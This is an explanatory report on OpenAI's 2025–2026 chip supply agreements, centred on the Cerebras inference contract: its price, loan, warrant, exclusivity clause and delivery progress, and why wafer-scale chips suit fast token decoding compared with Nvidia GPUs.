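# OpenAI's chip suppliers: the Cerebras deal beside Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom

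## What OpenAI has agreed to buy, and from whom

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, runs its artificial intelligence models on chips that it buys or rents from other companies. Until 2025 nearly all of those chips came from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. Between September 2025 and February 2026 OpenAI announced seven new agreements: two with Nvidia, one with its rival AMD, one with Broadcom to produce a chip designed by OpenAI, two with Amazon's cloud business, and one with Cerebras, a smaller firm whose processor is a single chip made from a whole silicon wafer. OpenAI (2026) announced the Cerebras deal, for 750 megawatts of computing, in January and described its strategy as building a "resilient portfolio".

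### Training, inference and accelerators

The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers while working through a large body of data, and it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model every time someone asks ChatGPT a question or gives a task to Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software. It has two stages that make different demands on a chip: reading the prompt (prefill) and producing the answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time (decode).

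The balance between training and inference has been shifting. In 2024 training chips were still in greater demand, but analysts thought inference chips might overtake them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* (2024). By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Each user adds to the cost of inference but not to the cost of training a model.

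An accelerator is a chip built to run the calculations of AI models, which consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs) and Trainium respectively. A custom chip is an accelerator designed for one customer's work. OpenAI's first, Jalapeño, came from its deal with Broadcom. Nvidia's Rubin chips handle both training and inference, while Jalapeño is only for inference, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026).

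### What a gigawatt buys

Companies usually state the size of these deals in units of electrical power. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW). Tech Digest compares 10 GW with the power needs of more than eight million American households. At that rate, the Cerebras deal would equal the needs of about 600,000. Power is a convenient unit because it is often a data center's scarcest resource. A site can run only as many chips as its grid connection and cooling allow, and a new connection can take years. Companies can also use power to agree on the size of an order before all the chips in it have been designed.

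A power figure gives only a rough idea of the number of chips. In its September 2025 announcement with Nvidia, OpenAI (2025) equated 10 GW with "millions of GPUs", which works out to at most about 5 kilowatts for each GPU and its share of the other equipment. It is unclear whether the 10 GW includes cooling and other data center overheads, because the announcement refers to both "10 gigawatts of AI datacenters" and "10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems".

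A deal's price can't be inferred from its capacity. OpenAI and Cerebras published no price for their 750 MW deal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, put it at more than $10 billion, or more than $13 billion per gigawatt. In its February 2026 deal with Amazon, OpenAI (2026) committed to about 2 GW of Trainium capacity as part of a $100 billion expansion over eight years, which would be as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. Amazon isn't necessarily more expensive, since the contracts may run for different lengths and the $100 billion may also pay for other services.

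Chip generation also matters because newer accelerators generally do more work per watt, so a gigawatt installed in 2029 should produce more than one installed in 2026. OpenAI (2025) described the AMD deal as beginning with the MI450 chip and continuing through later generations. The Amazon commitment covers Trainium3 and Trainium4, and Amazon expects to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027.

Delivery dates are often incomplete. For Nvidia's 10 GW, the companies gave a date for the first gigawatt but none for the other nine. For the Broadcom deal, OpenAI (2025) said Broadcom would finish deploying the equipment by the end of 2029.

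### How far a deal binds

Two deals with the same capacity can also differ in whether anyone has to go through with them.

The September 2025 Nvidia deal was a letter of intent, a signed statement of what two parties plan to agree. Such a letter generally leaves both free to walk away, although some clauses, such as one on confidentiality, may be binding. The companies expected to settle the details within weeks, but Reuters' *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026) reported that they were still negotiating at the start of February. The Broadcom deployment rests on a term sheet, which sets out the main terms for a later contract. OpenAI and Broadcom also had earlier agreements on developing and supplying the chips.

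A binding purchase contract requires the supplier to deliver and the buyer to pay, and either can owe damages for failing to do so. Later deliveries may still depend on conditions, so the buyer may have to take less than the announced capacity. OpenAI and AMD call their contract a "definitive agreement", the usual name for the final contract that follows a letter of intent or term sheet.

The AMD deal gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a fixed price. The warrant vests, or becomes usable, in portions as stated conditions are met. The first portion vests with the first gigawatt of chips, so OpenAI has a reason beyond the chips themselves to continue the order.

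In some of these deals, OpenAI pays to use machines that another company houses and runs, rather than buying chips. Cerebras will host its systems for OpenAI, Bloomberg reported, and Amazon will do the same with Trainium. OpenAI's 4.5 GW contract with the cloud company Oracle is also for "data center services", according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised OpenAI on it.

### The agreements

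The delivery dates below are the ones the companies gave when they announced each deal.

| Supplier | Announced | Headline capacity | Kind of commitment | First delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 22 September 2025 | At least 10 GW | Letter of intent | Second half of 2026 |
| AMD | 6 October 2025 | 6 GW | Definitive agreement | Second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom (OpenAI's custom chip) | 13 October 2025 | 10 GW | Term sheet | Second half of 2026 |
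| Amazon (Nvidia chips) | 3 November 2025 | Not stated | Service contract | Immediate |
| Cerebras | 14 January 2026 | 750 MW | Service contract | 2026 |
| Amazon (Trainium chips) | 27 February 2026 | About 2 GW | Service contract | Not stated |
| Nvidia (Vera Rubin systems) | 27 February 2026 | 5 GW | Not stated | Not stated |

The capacities do not add up to a reliable total, because OpenAI did not say in February whether the 5 GW of Nvidia systems counted towards the 10 GW of the previous September, and the November deal with Amazon has no power figure. OpenAI (2025) described the Amazon deal as a $38 billion commitment for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia GPUs. Without the rows for the February Nvidia systems and the Amazon deal, the headline figures come to 28.75 GW, of which Cerebras accounts for less than 3 percent. The Amazon deal adds a supplier but not a new make of chip, since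 Amazon is renting OpenAI more of Nvidia's.

The table omits the Oracle contract and a commitment to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft because both are for cloud capacity in general. Including them could count some chips twice. For example, when OpenAI (2026) unveiled Jalapeño in June, Broadcom's chief executive named Microsoft as one of the partners whose data centers would hold it.

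OpenAI may also buy chips from Google. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reported the same, citing one unnamed person, and added that the final terms were not yet known. OpenAI and Google declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a few days later LeMagIT's *L'idée discutable d'OpenAI d'acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partly confirmed the plan. OpenAI has also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, according to *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026).

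### How OpenAI came to rely on Nvidia

Nvidia has supplied OpenAI since 2016, when it delivered one of its first DGX supercomputers to the laboratory. Later, OpenAI got access to Nvidia's chips mainly through Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed in return to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Barchart puts Microsoft's total investment by early 2025 at $13 billion. For most of that time, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing capacity.

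OpenAI depended on one exclusive cloud provider, Microsoft, which depended largely on one chip designer, Nvidia. Nvidia held more than 80 percent of the market in 2024, according to Reuters, and Microsoft was among the customers looking for a way around shortages and rising prices. As late as June 2026, Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI had relied "almost exclusively" on Nvidia for both training and inference, with Cerebras a recent addition.

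OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing capacity from suppliers other than Microsoft in two steps. In January 2025, NBC San Diego reported, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position but kept a right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wanted. heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then spoken several times of a lack of computing capacity. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right too, in the same settlement in which OpenAI contracted to buy the further $250 billion of Azure services.

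OpenAI had begun looking for other chips earlier, at first because of supply and cost. Computing was its largest expense in 2024, when it projected a $5 billion loss on $3.7 billion in revenue, according to Reuters' sources. OpenAI considered raising money for a network of chip factories but dropped the idea as too slow and expensive. It put together a chip design team of about 20 people, began work with Broadcom on an inference chip, and planned to use AMD's MI300X accelerators through Azure.

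During 2025 a third complaint arose, about speed. Seven people told Reuters that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how fast Nvidia's hardware could produce answers for some work, such as writing software. One of them said staff blamed the hardware for some of Codex's weakness. Another source said OpenAI wanted different hardware for about a tenth of its future inference. OpenAI discussed fast chips with Cerebras and another startup, Groq. Nvidia then struck a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq, which one source said ended Groq's talks with OpenAI.

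OpenAI was much more positive about Nvidia in public. A spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia powered the vast majority of OpenAI's inference and gave the best performance per dollar. Altman wrote on the same day that Nvidia makes "the best AI chips in the world" (Gallagher, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*). Both accounts can be true, because a chip may be the cheapest way to serve millions of people at once and still be too slow for a programmer waiting for an answer.

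### The "resilient portfolio"

In the Cerebras announcement, OpenAI executive Sachin Katti said OpenAI's aim was "a resilient portfolio that matches the right systems to the right workloads". Cerebras would contribute low-latency inference, which shortens the time each user waits for a response. Cerebras (2026) published the same statement on its site.

Katti's sentence combines two claims. The first is that buying from enough suppliers makes OpenAI resilient, because no single supplier can stop it by failing to deliver, raising prices or favoring another customer. The second is that different kinds of work run better on different chips, so a mixed fleet matched to the work should outperform a uniform one of the same cost.

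These claims need different evidence, and they can conflict. For resilience, OpenAI needs chips that could take over the same work if Nvidia's deliveries stopped. Two makers of similar GPUs would meet that need, even if neither was better at anything. Matching chips to the work they suit best favors specialized chips, which make poor substitutes. Jalapeño, for example, cannot replace Nvidia chips in training, where OpenAI says Nvidia matters most, according to Axios. If every chip did only the work it suited best, OpenAI could have half a dozen suppliers and still be unable to do one kind of work when one of them failed.

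Katti did not name Nvidia. The common view that OpenAI is trying to depend less on Nvidia comes mainly from the press. Reuters wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had examined ways to diversify its chip supply, and Axios gave reducing dependence on Nvidia as one motive for Jalapeño, along with lower costs and more capacity. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip work, spoke to Axios about "full stack control". Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said more bluntly that a leading AI company "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU", but he has a commercial interest because Broadcom sells an alternative. Altman's remarks have tended to favor Nvidia. When the two companies announced their 10 GW letter of intent, Nvidia quoted him as saying that no other partner could build at such scale and speed.

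OpenAI may have made many of the same purchases simply because it wants more computing power than any one company can supply. Reports of its plan to buy Google chips differ on the motive. *OpenAI wants to buy AI chips from Google* (Kitson, 2026) presented the plan as a way to reduce reliance on Nvidia, while Bloomberg called it part of a "multipronged bid to quickly add more AI processing power". If Bloomberg is right, OpenAI could keep adding suppliers while still buying every chip Nvidia will sell it. Nvidia's share of OpenAI's chips would fall, but OpenAI would have no spare capacity if Nvidia's deliveries stopped.

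## The Cerebras contract: terms and delivery

Many terms of the Cerebras deal became public only in May 2026, when Cerebras listed its shares on Nasdaq and published a prospectus. The prospectus (Cerebras, 2026) describes a binding "Master Relationship Agreement" under which Cerebras must deliver 750 MW of computing capacity for inference and OpenAI must buy it.

The companies reached the agreement in about four months. According to The American Bazaar, talks began in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open models ran more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs. They signed a term sheet just before Thanksgiving, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Weinberg, in *Cerebras' Plum OpenAI Deal Is a Double-Edged Sword*, dates OpenAI's commitment to 24 December, when Nvidia's deal with Groq was also in the news. The public announcement came three weeks later.

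### Capacity and price

Cerebras expects to bring the 750 MW online in stages from 2026 through 2028. The prospectus refers to an initial 250 MW, and an even pace would mean 250 MW a year. OpenAI commits to each stage for three or four years and can extend that to a maximum of five. The commitment is "take-or-pay", so OpenAI owes the fees whether or not it uses the capacity.

OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 GW, for delivery by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 GW. The companies would still need to agree on delivery dates.

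Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion in its prospectus. In January, Bloomberg and Reuters had reported about half that, more than $10 billion. The capacity is 750 MW in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from a larger order. According to TechInformed, *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report a value, of around $10 billion.

The price also does not seem to have gone up after January. Cerebras's backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) already stood at $24.6 billion on 31 December 2025, and the company attributes a significant amount of that to OpenAI. The reported figure of "more than $10 billion" was true but a poor guide to the size of the deal, perhaps because the reporters' sources left out some of the costs that OpenAI pays on top of the computing itself, or because they gave a cautious minimum.

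At a contract price of $20 billion, OpenAI is paying about $27 billion per gigawatt, or roughly $7 billion to $9 billion per gigawatt per year over three or four years of service.

The final bill is still uncertain because OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for some data center costs, including rent, construction, security and electricity. Cerebras included these reimbursements in its backlog for the initial 250 MW but not for the other 500 MW, because they were too hard to predict. OpenAI's payments should therefore exceed its share of Cerebras's backlog.

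At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to earn about 15 percent of its backlog, or $3.7 billion, by the end of 2027. It expected to earn another 43 percent in 2028 and 2029 and the rest from 2030 onward.

### Data centers and the right to cancel

Cerebras builds or leases the data centers where it runs its machines for OpenAI. It mostly leases its space from other companies, in the United States and Canada, and was expanding to other countries at the time of the prospectus.

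Under the contract, Cerebras must spread the capacity across a specified number of data centers, with a minimum amount at each campus, unless the two companies agree otherwise. It must also meet physical security and cybersecurity requirements. Spreading the machines out makes it less likely that one power failure will cut off all of the capacity, but it leaves Cerebras with fewer suitable sites to choose from.

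Cerebras takes on risk because its leases can last much longer than OpenAI's commitment. In March 2026 it signed a ten-year lease for a Canadian data center, with minimum payments of about $2.2 billion. OpenAI could stop paying for a given stage of capacity after three or four years, and Cerebras warns investors that OpenAI may not renew. Cerebras would then have to find another customer for the machines or pay for space it didn't need.

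OpenAI can cancel part or all of the contract if Cerebras misses the delivery dates for a stage of capacity, or if the service falls short of agreed standards by more than a certain amount. Cerebras may still owe service credits, refunds or damages for smaller failures. A delay caused by a landlord may not excuse Cerebras, and the landlord's penalty payments may not cover what Cerebras owes its customers.

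This makes Cerebras's position riskier than the size of its backlog suggests. If a building opens late, the company could lose future revenue as well as the revenue from the months of delay. Cerebras says that data center providers have let it down before and that it has had disputes with some of them.

OpenAI's right to cancel protects its money better than its supply of computing. It could stop paying for capacity that never arrived, but it would still have to find a replacement, and few companies sell machines as fast as Cerebras's. If OpenAI wanted the machines badly enough, it might prefer to accept a delay.

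### The $1 billion loan

In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data center construction. The loan was about twice Cerebras's 2025 revenue of $510 million. Cerebras separately raised $1 billion by selling shares in early 2026, and then $6.4 billion from its stock market listing, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026).

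The loan carries 6 percent interest, or about $60 million a year on the full amount. Cerebras will repay it in equal installments over three years, starting once it has delivered the last of the initial 250 MW. It must finish repaying by 31 December 2032 and can repay early without a penalty.

Cerebras can repay OpenAI's $1 billion loan in cash or by providing computing capacity, hardware or other services. OpenAI waives the interest on any part not repaid in cash. If Cerebras repays the whole loan in computing capacity, OpenAI will in effect have paid for that capacity in advance.

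The loan also gives OpenAI more power over Cerebras. If the contract ends for any reason other than an uncorrected serious breach by OpenAI, OpenAI may demand immediate repayment of the outstanding balance and interest. It may also tell the bank holding the loan money to stop following Cerebras's instructions, and then decide what happens to the money. The same can happen after certain other "trigger events". Cerebras could therefore lose its biggest source of future revenue and have to repay the loan at the same time. That danger was greatest before the listing, when Cerebras had much less cash.

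### The warrant

When the two companies signed the contract, Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 33,445,026 shares at $0.00001 each. Once OpenAI meets the warrant's conditions, it can buy all of them for about $334.

| Shares | Part of the warrant | Condition for vesting |
|---|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | 13% | Cerebras receives OpenAI's loan (met in January 2026) |
| 5,574,171 | 17% | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever happens first |
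| 23,411,518 | 70% | In several portions, on committed delivery dates for computing capacity |

For the second condition, Cerebras calculates its market value from the average share price over 30 days, so a brief jump in the price wouldn't satisfy it. The third condition covers both the 750 MW and the optional 1.25 GW, so OpenAI can earn the whole warrant only if it buys the full 2 GW.

In its 2025 accounts, Cerebras judged that OpenAI would probably earn the shares tied to the loan, to the market value or fees, and to the 750 MW. It didn't consider the shares tied to the extra 1.25 GW probable, so at that point it wasn't counting on OpenAI to use its option.

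The warrant expires on 24 December 2035, or sooner if OpenAI has neither a binding commitment to buy capacity nor any payments due under the contract. In that case, OpenAI has five business days to buy the shares it has earned. The shares carry no votes while OpenAI holds them, so the warrant gives it a financial interest in Cerebras but no say in how the company is run. They generally become ordinary voting shares when OpenAI sells them.

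OpenAI had earned the first portion by the time of the listing but had not yet exercised it. According to Cerebras's records of the shares it had issued, all 2,026,025 non-voting shares that existed on 31 March 2026 had gone to the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the owner of the Canadian data center.

The $40 billion market value required for the second portion works out to about $179 per share, based on the number of shares after the listing. Cerebras sold its shares to the public at $185, so if the price held at that level, OpenAI would have met the condition by the end of June. The first two portions total about 10 million shares, or roughly 4.3 percent of the company, though that percentage falls slightly as employees exercise their stock options. OpenAI's stake would be about 2 percent with only the first portion and about 13 percent with the entire warrant.

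The warrant makes the computing cheaper for OpenAI, by an amount that depends on Cerebras's share price. It also gives OpenAI a reason to want Cerebras to succeed, including in selling to other customers.

### Exclusivity and other customers

Cerebras says its agreement with OpenAI restricts it from supporting, working with, or selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors". It warns investors that such clauses may cause it to lose business with leading AI companies and make it harder to find new sources of revenue.

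The clause may be worth almost as much to OpenAI as the computing capacity. If users prefer faster answers, OpenAI benefits from being fast, and benefits more if its rivals can't buy the same machines. The clause still allows some sales, because it covers only certain products and companies.

Cerebras needed new customers before the OpenAI deal. In 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi accounted for 62 percent of its revenue and G42 for another 24 percent. OpenAI accounted for none because deliveries had not begun. Cerebras first filed to go public in 2024 but postponed the listing several times, according to Storyboard18. The OpenAI contract gave it a large American customer but shifted its dependence from the university and G42 to OpenAI.

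Cerebras has since found other buyers, mainly among cloud companies. In March 2026 it signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services, which would be the first of the largest cloud companies to install Cerebras machines in its own data centers. The terms on price, minimum capacity and exclusivity were binding from the start. Amazon also gets a warrant to buy up to 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at $100 each, which it will earn mostly by buying far more than its initial order. By June they had signed a final agreement, according to MarketBeat (2026).

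Two more cloud deals followed in November. Oracle will offer Cerebras's inference technology from 2027, and Cerebras also has an agreement with one of the world's three largest cloud companies, according to 证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). That company appears to be Microsoft. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, credited the Microsoft deal with helping to lift Cerebras's share price by 17 percent. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told CNBC that revenue from Microsoft could begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

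These deals make Cerebras less likely to run out of money before it has delivered everything it promised. But the new customers will also want machines in 2027 and 2028, when Cerebras is due to deliver much of OpenAI's capacity, which may leave fewer for OpenAI. OpenAI's right to cancel gives Cerebras a strong reason to serve OpenAI first.

### What Cerebras had delivered by late 2026

Some of OpenAI's capacity was in use by summer. In its second-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) described itself as a launch partner for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. It had 600 MW of data center capacity under contract in August and expected to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold during the year.

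The 600 MW figure refers to space that Cerebras has arranged to use for all its customers, not to machines that are running. Even if Cerebras gave all of it to OpenAI, it would need another 150 MW to complete the order.

Cerebras's revenue gives a better idea of how much was running. The company had revenue of $210.8 million in the third quarter, including $141.9 million from cloud and other services, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Cloud revenue was 265 percent higher than a year earlier, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. OpenAI buys a cloud service, so it probably accounted for no more than 67 percent of total revenue, which was the cloud business's share.

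At $20 billion for 750 MW over four years, 250 MW would bring in about $417 million a quarter. Cerebras's cloud revenue from all customers was well under half of that. Its reported revenue is lower than what customers pay, because accounting rules require it to subtract part of the value of the warrants it has given them. This deduction was $36.4 million in the third quarter. Even with all of it added back, cloud revenue would account for only about 107 MW at the same rate.

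OpenAI was therefore probably paying for an average of about 100 MW or less between July and September. This rough estimate assumes that OpenAI pays the same price for early and later capacity, and it doesn't capture how much Cerebras switched on near the end of the quarter. Subtracting other customers' share of the revenue would lower the figure.

Cerebras expected much faster growth in the fourth quarter. It forecast "core" revenue, which excludes the warrant charge, of $310 million to $330 million, up from $230.9 million in the third quarter. If all of that growth came from OpenAI, it would represent another 50 or 60 MW. The average for the quarter would still be well below 250 MW, although Cerebras could get closer to that by the end of December.

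The main obstacle seems to have been data center space. In June, Cerebras said that, to meet demand, it was temporarily renting back capacity it had installed for an existing client. Quartz (2026) reported that this would lower the profit margin of Cerebras's cloud business by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. A company wouldn't normally accept such a cost if it had enough space of its own. Building more chips would not have been enough, because the machines also need power and liquid cooling, which many existing buildings can't provide without extensive work.

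Chip production could become a problem later because Cerebras relies on other companies to make the processors it designs, and several of its parts come from a single supplier. It generally has no long-term agreements that guarantee it a share of those suppliers' production.

Cerebras has become more optimistic about 2027. In August it expected core revenue to more than double that year, according to the earnings call published by Webull (2026). By November it was aiming for three times its 2026 revenue, which it expected to be between $940 million and $960 million. Revenue for the two years would then total about $3.8 billion, close to the $3.7 billion it had expected from its backlog over the same period.

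The match suggests that Cerebras still expects to deliver roughly on schedule, but it doesn't prove this, because the $3.8 billion includes hardware sales and new customers that were not in the original backlog. The match also depends on a very rapid expansion in 2027. The backlog has barely changed. It was about $25 billion in August, when Cerebras still had to provide most of the computing capacity it had sold.

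### Sam Altman's investment

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is an investor in Cerebras. OpenAI reportedly first considered using Cerebras's chips in 2017, shortly after Altman first invested, according to SiliconANGLE. Storyboard18 reported that OpenAI once explored buying Cerebras outright.

This creates a conflict of interest. As head of OpenAI, Altman should want to pay Cerebras as little as possible, but he also owns shares in Cerebras and benefits if it wins a large contract at a high price. OpenAI's order could increase the value of his shares even if another supplier would have served OpenAI better.

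Those shares became much more valuable around the time of the deal. Investors paid $36.23 per share in a funding round that began in September 2025. Cerebras valued its shares at $82.02 when it issued OpenAI's warrant in December, sold more at $89.02 in early 2026, and listed at $185 in May. The OpenAI contract was probably one of the main causes, but demand for fast inference was also growing, and Nvidia's deal with Groq had drawn attention to companies like Cerebras.

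The prospectus lists every shareholder known to own more than 5 percent of Cerebras, and Altman is not among them. But even 1 percent of the company was worth about $400 million at the listing price, so a stake below the 5 percent threshold could still be significant.

OpenAI also appears to have had good reasons of its own for the deal. Its staff had complained about the speed of Nvidia's hardware, and it had held talks with Groq as well as Cerebras. It obtained favorable terms, including nearly free shares, limits on Cerebras's sales to OpenAI's competitors and the right to cancel if Cerebras delivers late. Those terms don't seem overly generous to Cerebras, but they don't establish whether OpenAI would have chosen the same supplier if its chief executive had no stake in Cerebras.

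Cerebras says in its prospectus that it believes the terms of its deals with insiders and major partners, including OpenAI, were comparable to those it would have reached with an unrelated company. That statement is meant to reassure Cerebras's shareholders that the terms weren't too generous to the other parties. The concern about Altman is that OpenAI might have paid too much. Whether that concern is justified depends on the size of his stake in Cerebras and his role in OpenAI's decision.

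## Which chips suit which work: the case of fast inference

Fast inference is a good test of OpenAI's claim that different work runs better on different chips. In August 2026 OpenAI offered its most capable model on both GPUs and Cerebras's wafers. Some weeks later it reportedly ran a newer model's fast mode on Nvidia hardware.

### Prefill and decode

A language model consists mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To process a token, a chip fetches weights from memory and multiplies them with the token's data, layer by layer. The chip fetches and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two limits its speed.

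In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens. Because the chip does many calculations for each byte it fetches, prefill speed depends mainly on how fast it can calculate. During this stage the system also stores intermediate results for every token, known as the key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt again for each word of the answer.

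Decode is slower because each new token depends on the one before. For each token, the chip has to read the weights and the cache from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. It spends most of its time moving data, so memory bandwidth limits decode speed.

*Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a study by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measured this difference in operations per byte fetched. Decoding for one user involves about 2 operations per byte. Recent GPUs need more than 1,000 to keep their calculating units fully busy, so nearly all of a GPU's calculating power sits idle when it decodes for one user. Cerebras's current processor, the WSE-3, needs 0.74.

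Operators avoid this waste by batching, or decoding for many users at once. The GPU fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch, so total output rises steeply. But the GPU also has more calculations to do and a separate cache to read for each user, so everyone waits longer for the next token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, which collects results from the firm's public benchmark, gives an example. Raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the total output of each GPU by about 97 percent, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

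### The bandwidth limit

Memory bandwidth puts a ceiling on how fast one user can receive tokens:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model reads 100 gigabytes for each token. An Nvidia B200 GPU can move 8 terabytes per second, so it can produce at most 80 tokens per second for one user. The WSE-3 can move 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, so its limit is 210,000 tokens per second, more than 2,600 times as high.

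Many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token, so the bytes read per token can be much less than the size of the model. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, reads about 21 GB per token when each weight takes up four bits, according to SemiAnalysis. Operators can also exceed the ceiling with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass.

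No real system comes close to 210,000 tokens per second. One reason is that the WSE-3 would run out of calculating power first. If each weight takes up one byte, 100 GB of weights require about 200 billion operations per token. Xie and colleagues put the WSE-3's practical maximum at 15.6 quadrillion operations per second, which would allow 78,000 tokens. (Cerebras advertises a figure eight times as high, which assumes that the chip can skip seven out of eight operations.)

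The 21 petabytes per second is also a total for 900,000 small cores, each reading the memory next to it. A core adds to that total only while it is working. A model's layers run in order, so while one layer is processing a token, the cores that hold other layers can't help with that token.

The largest loss probably comes from delays between steps. A model that reads 100 GB per token doesn't fit on one wafer, so data must pass between wafers, and each crossing takes a fixed amount of time. At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds to pass through the model. If each crossing took 20 microseconds, a model spread over 23 wafers would spend about a third of that time on crossings.

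GPUs fall short of their theoretical speed for similar reasons. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second from memory, which should allow about 3,000 tokens per second from GLM-5 at four bits per weight, or about 1,500 at eight bits. In tests at eight bits, SemiAnalysis measured between 340 and 494, depending on the length of the prompt, even with special software. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, and starting and stopping them takes time. GPU memory bandwidth has also grown two- or threefold with each generation, while the memory's response time hasn't improved.

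### A chip the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon and cut them apart, but Cerebras leaves the disc in one piece. Its WSE-3 chip consists of 84 identical sections, with wiring across the gaps where a saw would usually cut, and covers 46,225 square millimeters. Some defects are inevitable on a chip that large, so Cerebras builds 970,000 cores, uses 900,000, and routes data around the faulty ones.

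About half of the wafer is SRAM, fast memory built into the chip. GPUs keep a model's weights in HBM, which sits beside the processor and is slower but holds much more. The WSE-3 has 44 GB of SRAM, while each of Nvidia's current Blackwell Ultra GPUs has 288 GB of HBM.

Wafers are expensive to use because each has only 44 GB of memory. A model with 1,000 GB of weights needs at least 23 wafers. That would leave only 12 GB for the key-value caches of all users, so in practice the operator would need more. Four Blackwell Ultra GPUs could hold the same weights with 152 GB to spare.

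Xie and colleagues estimated that a customer could get five racks of Nvidia's GB300 instead of 24 Cerebras CS-3 systems, each built around one wafer. The racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, while the wafers would have about 1 terabyte of SRAM. The wafers would answer each user much faster, but the racks could serve far more people.

A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, so the 750 MW in OpenAI's order could power at most 30,000 of them, with nothing left for cooling and other equipment. Together, those chips could hold about 1,300 copies of a 1,000 GB model.

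Linking wafers together is difficult too. A WSE-3 can exchange only 150 GB per second with other hardware, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbors. Cerebras can't add connections only along the edge, because all 84 sections of the wafer have to be identical for the wiring between them to line up. The sections in the middle would need the same connections, which would lead nowhere.

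Cerebras works around this by giving each wafer a few of the model's layers. The weights stay in place, and only the small intermediate results pass from one wafer to the next. This is efficient only if every wafer is kept busy, so a chain of 23 wafers needs at least 23 groups of requests in progress at once, and all of their caches take up scarce SRAM.

In May 2026 this led Xie and colleagues to doubt that Cerebras could serve large models economically, especially with long prompts. They had collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools and found that almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the maximum on Cerebras's public service at the time. Newer manufacturing processes won't help much, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. The WSE-3 has only 10 percent more SRAM than its predecessor.

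虎嗅网's *Cerebras的故事* (June 2026) described Cerebras's stock market value as a bet that small models, trained to imitate large ones, would soon be good enough for most work. OpenAI's first model on Cerebras was a small model of this kind.

### What OpenAI ran on which chips in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model that runs on the WSE-3, on 12 February. It was OpenAI's first production model to run on Cerebras's chips rather than Nvidia's, according to InfoQ (2026). ChatGPT Pro subscribers could try it as a preview. Codex-Spark produced more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex and could handle only text.

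ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* describes a demonstration in which Codex-Spark programmed a simple game in 9 seconds and the larger model took nearly 43. OpenAI had changed both the model and the chip, so the demonstration doesn't show how much of the difference came from each.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presented Cerebras as a supplement to GPUs for work that needed extremely low latency. It described GPUs as "foundational" to both training and inference and said that they gave the most cost-effective tokens for broad use.

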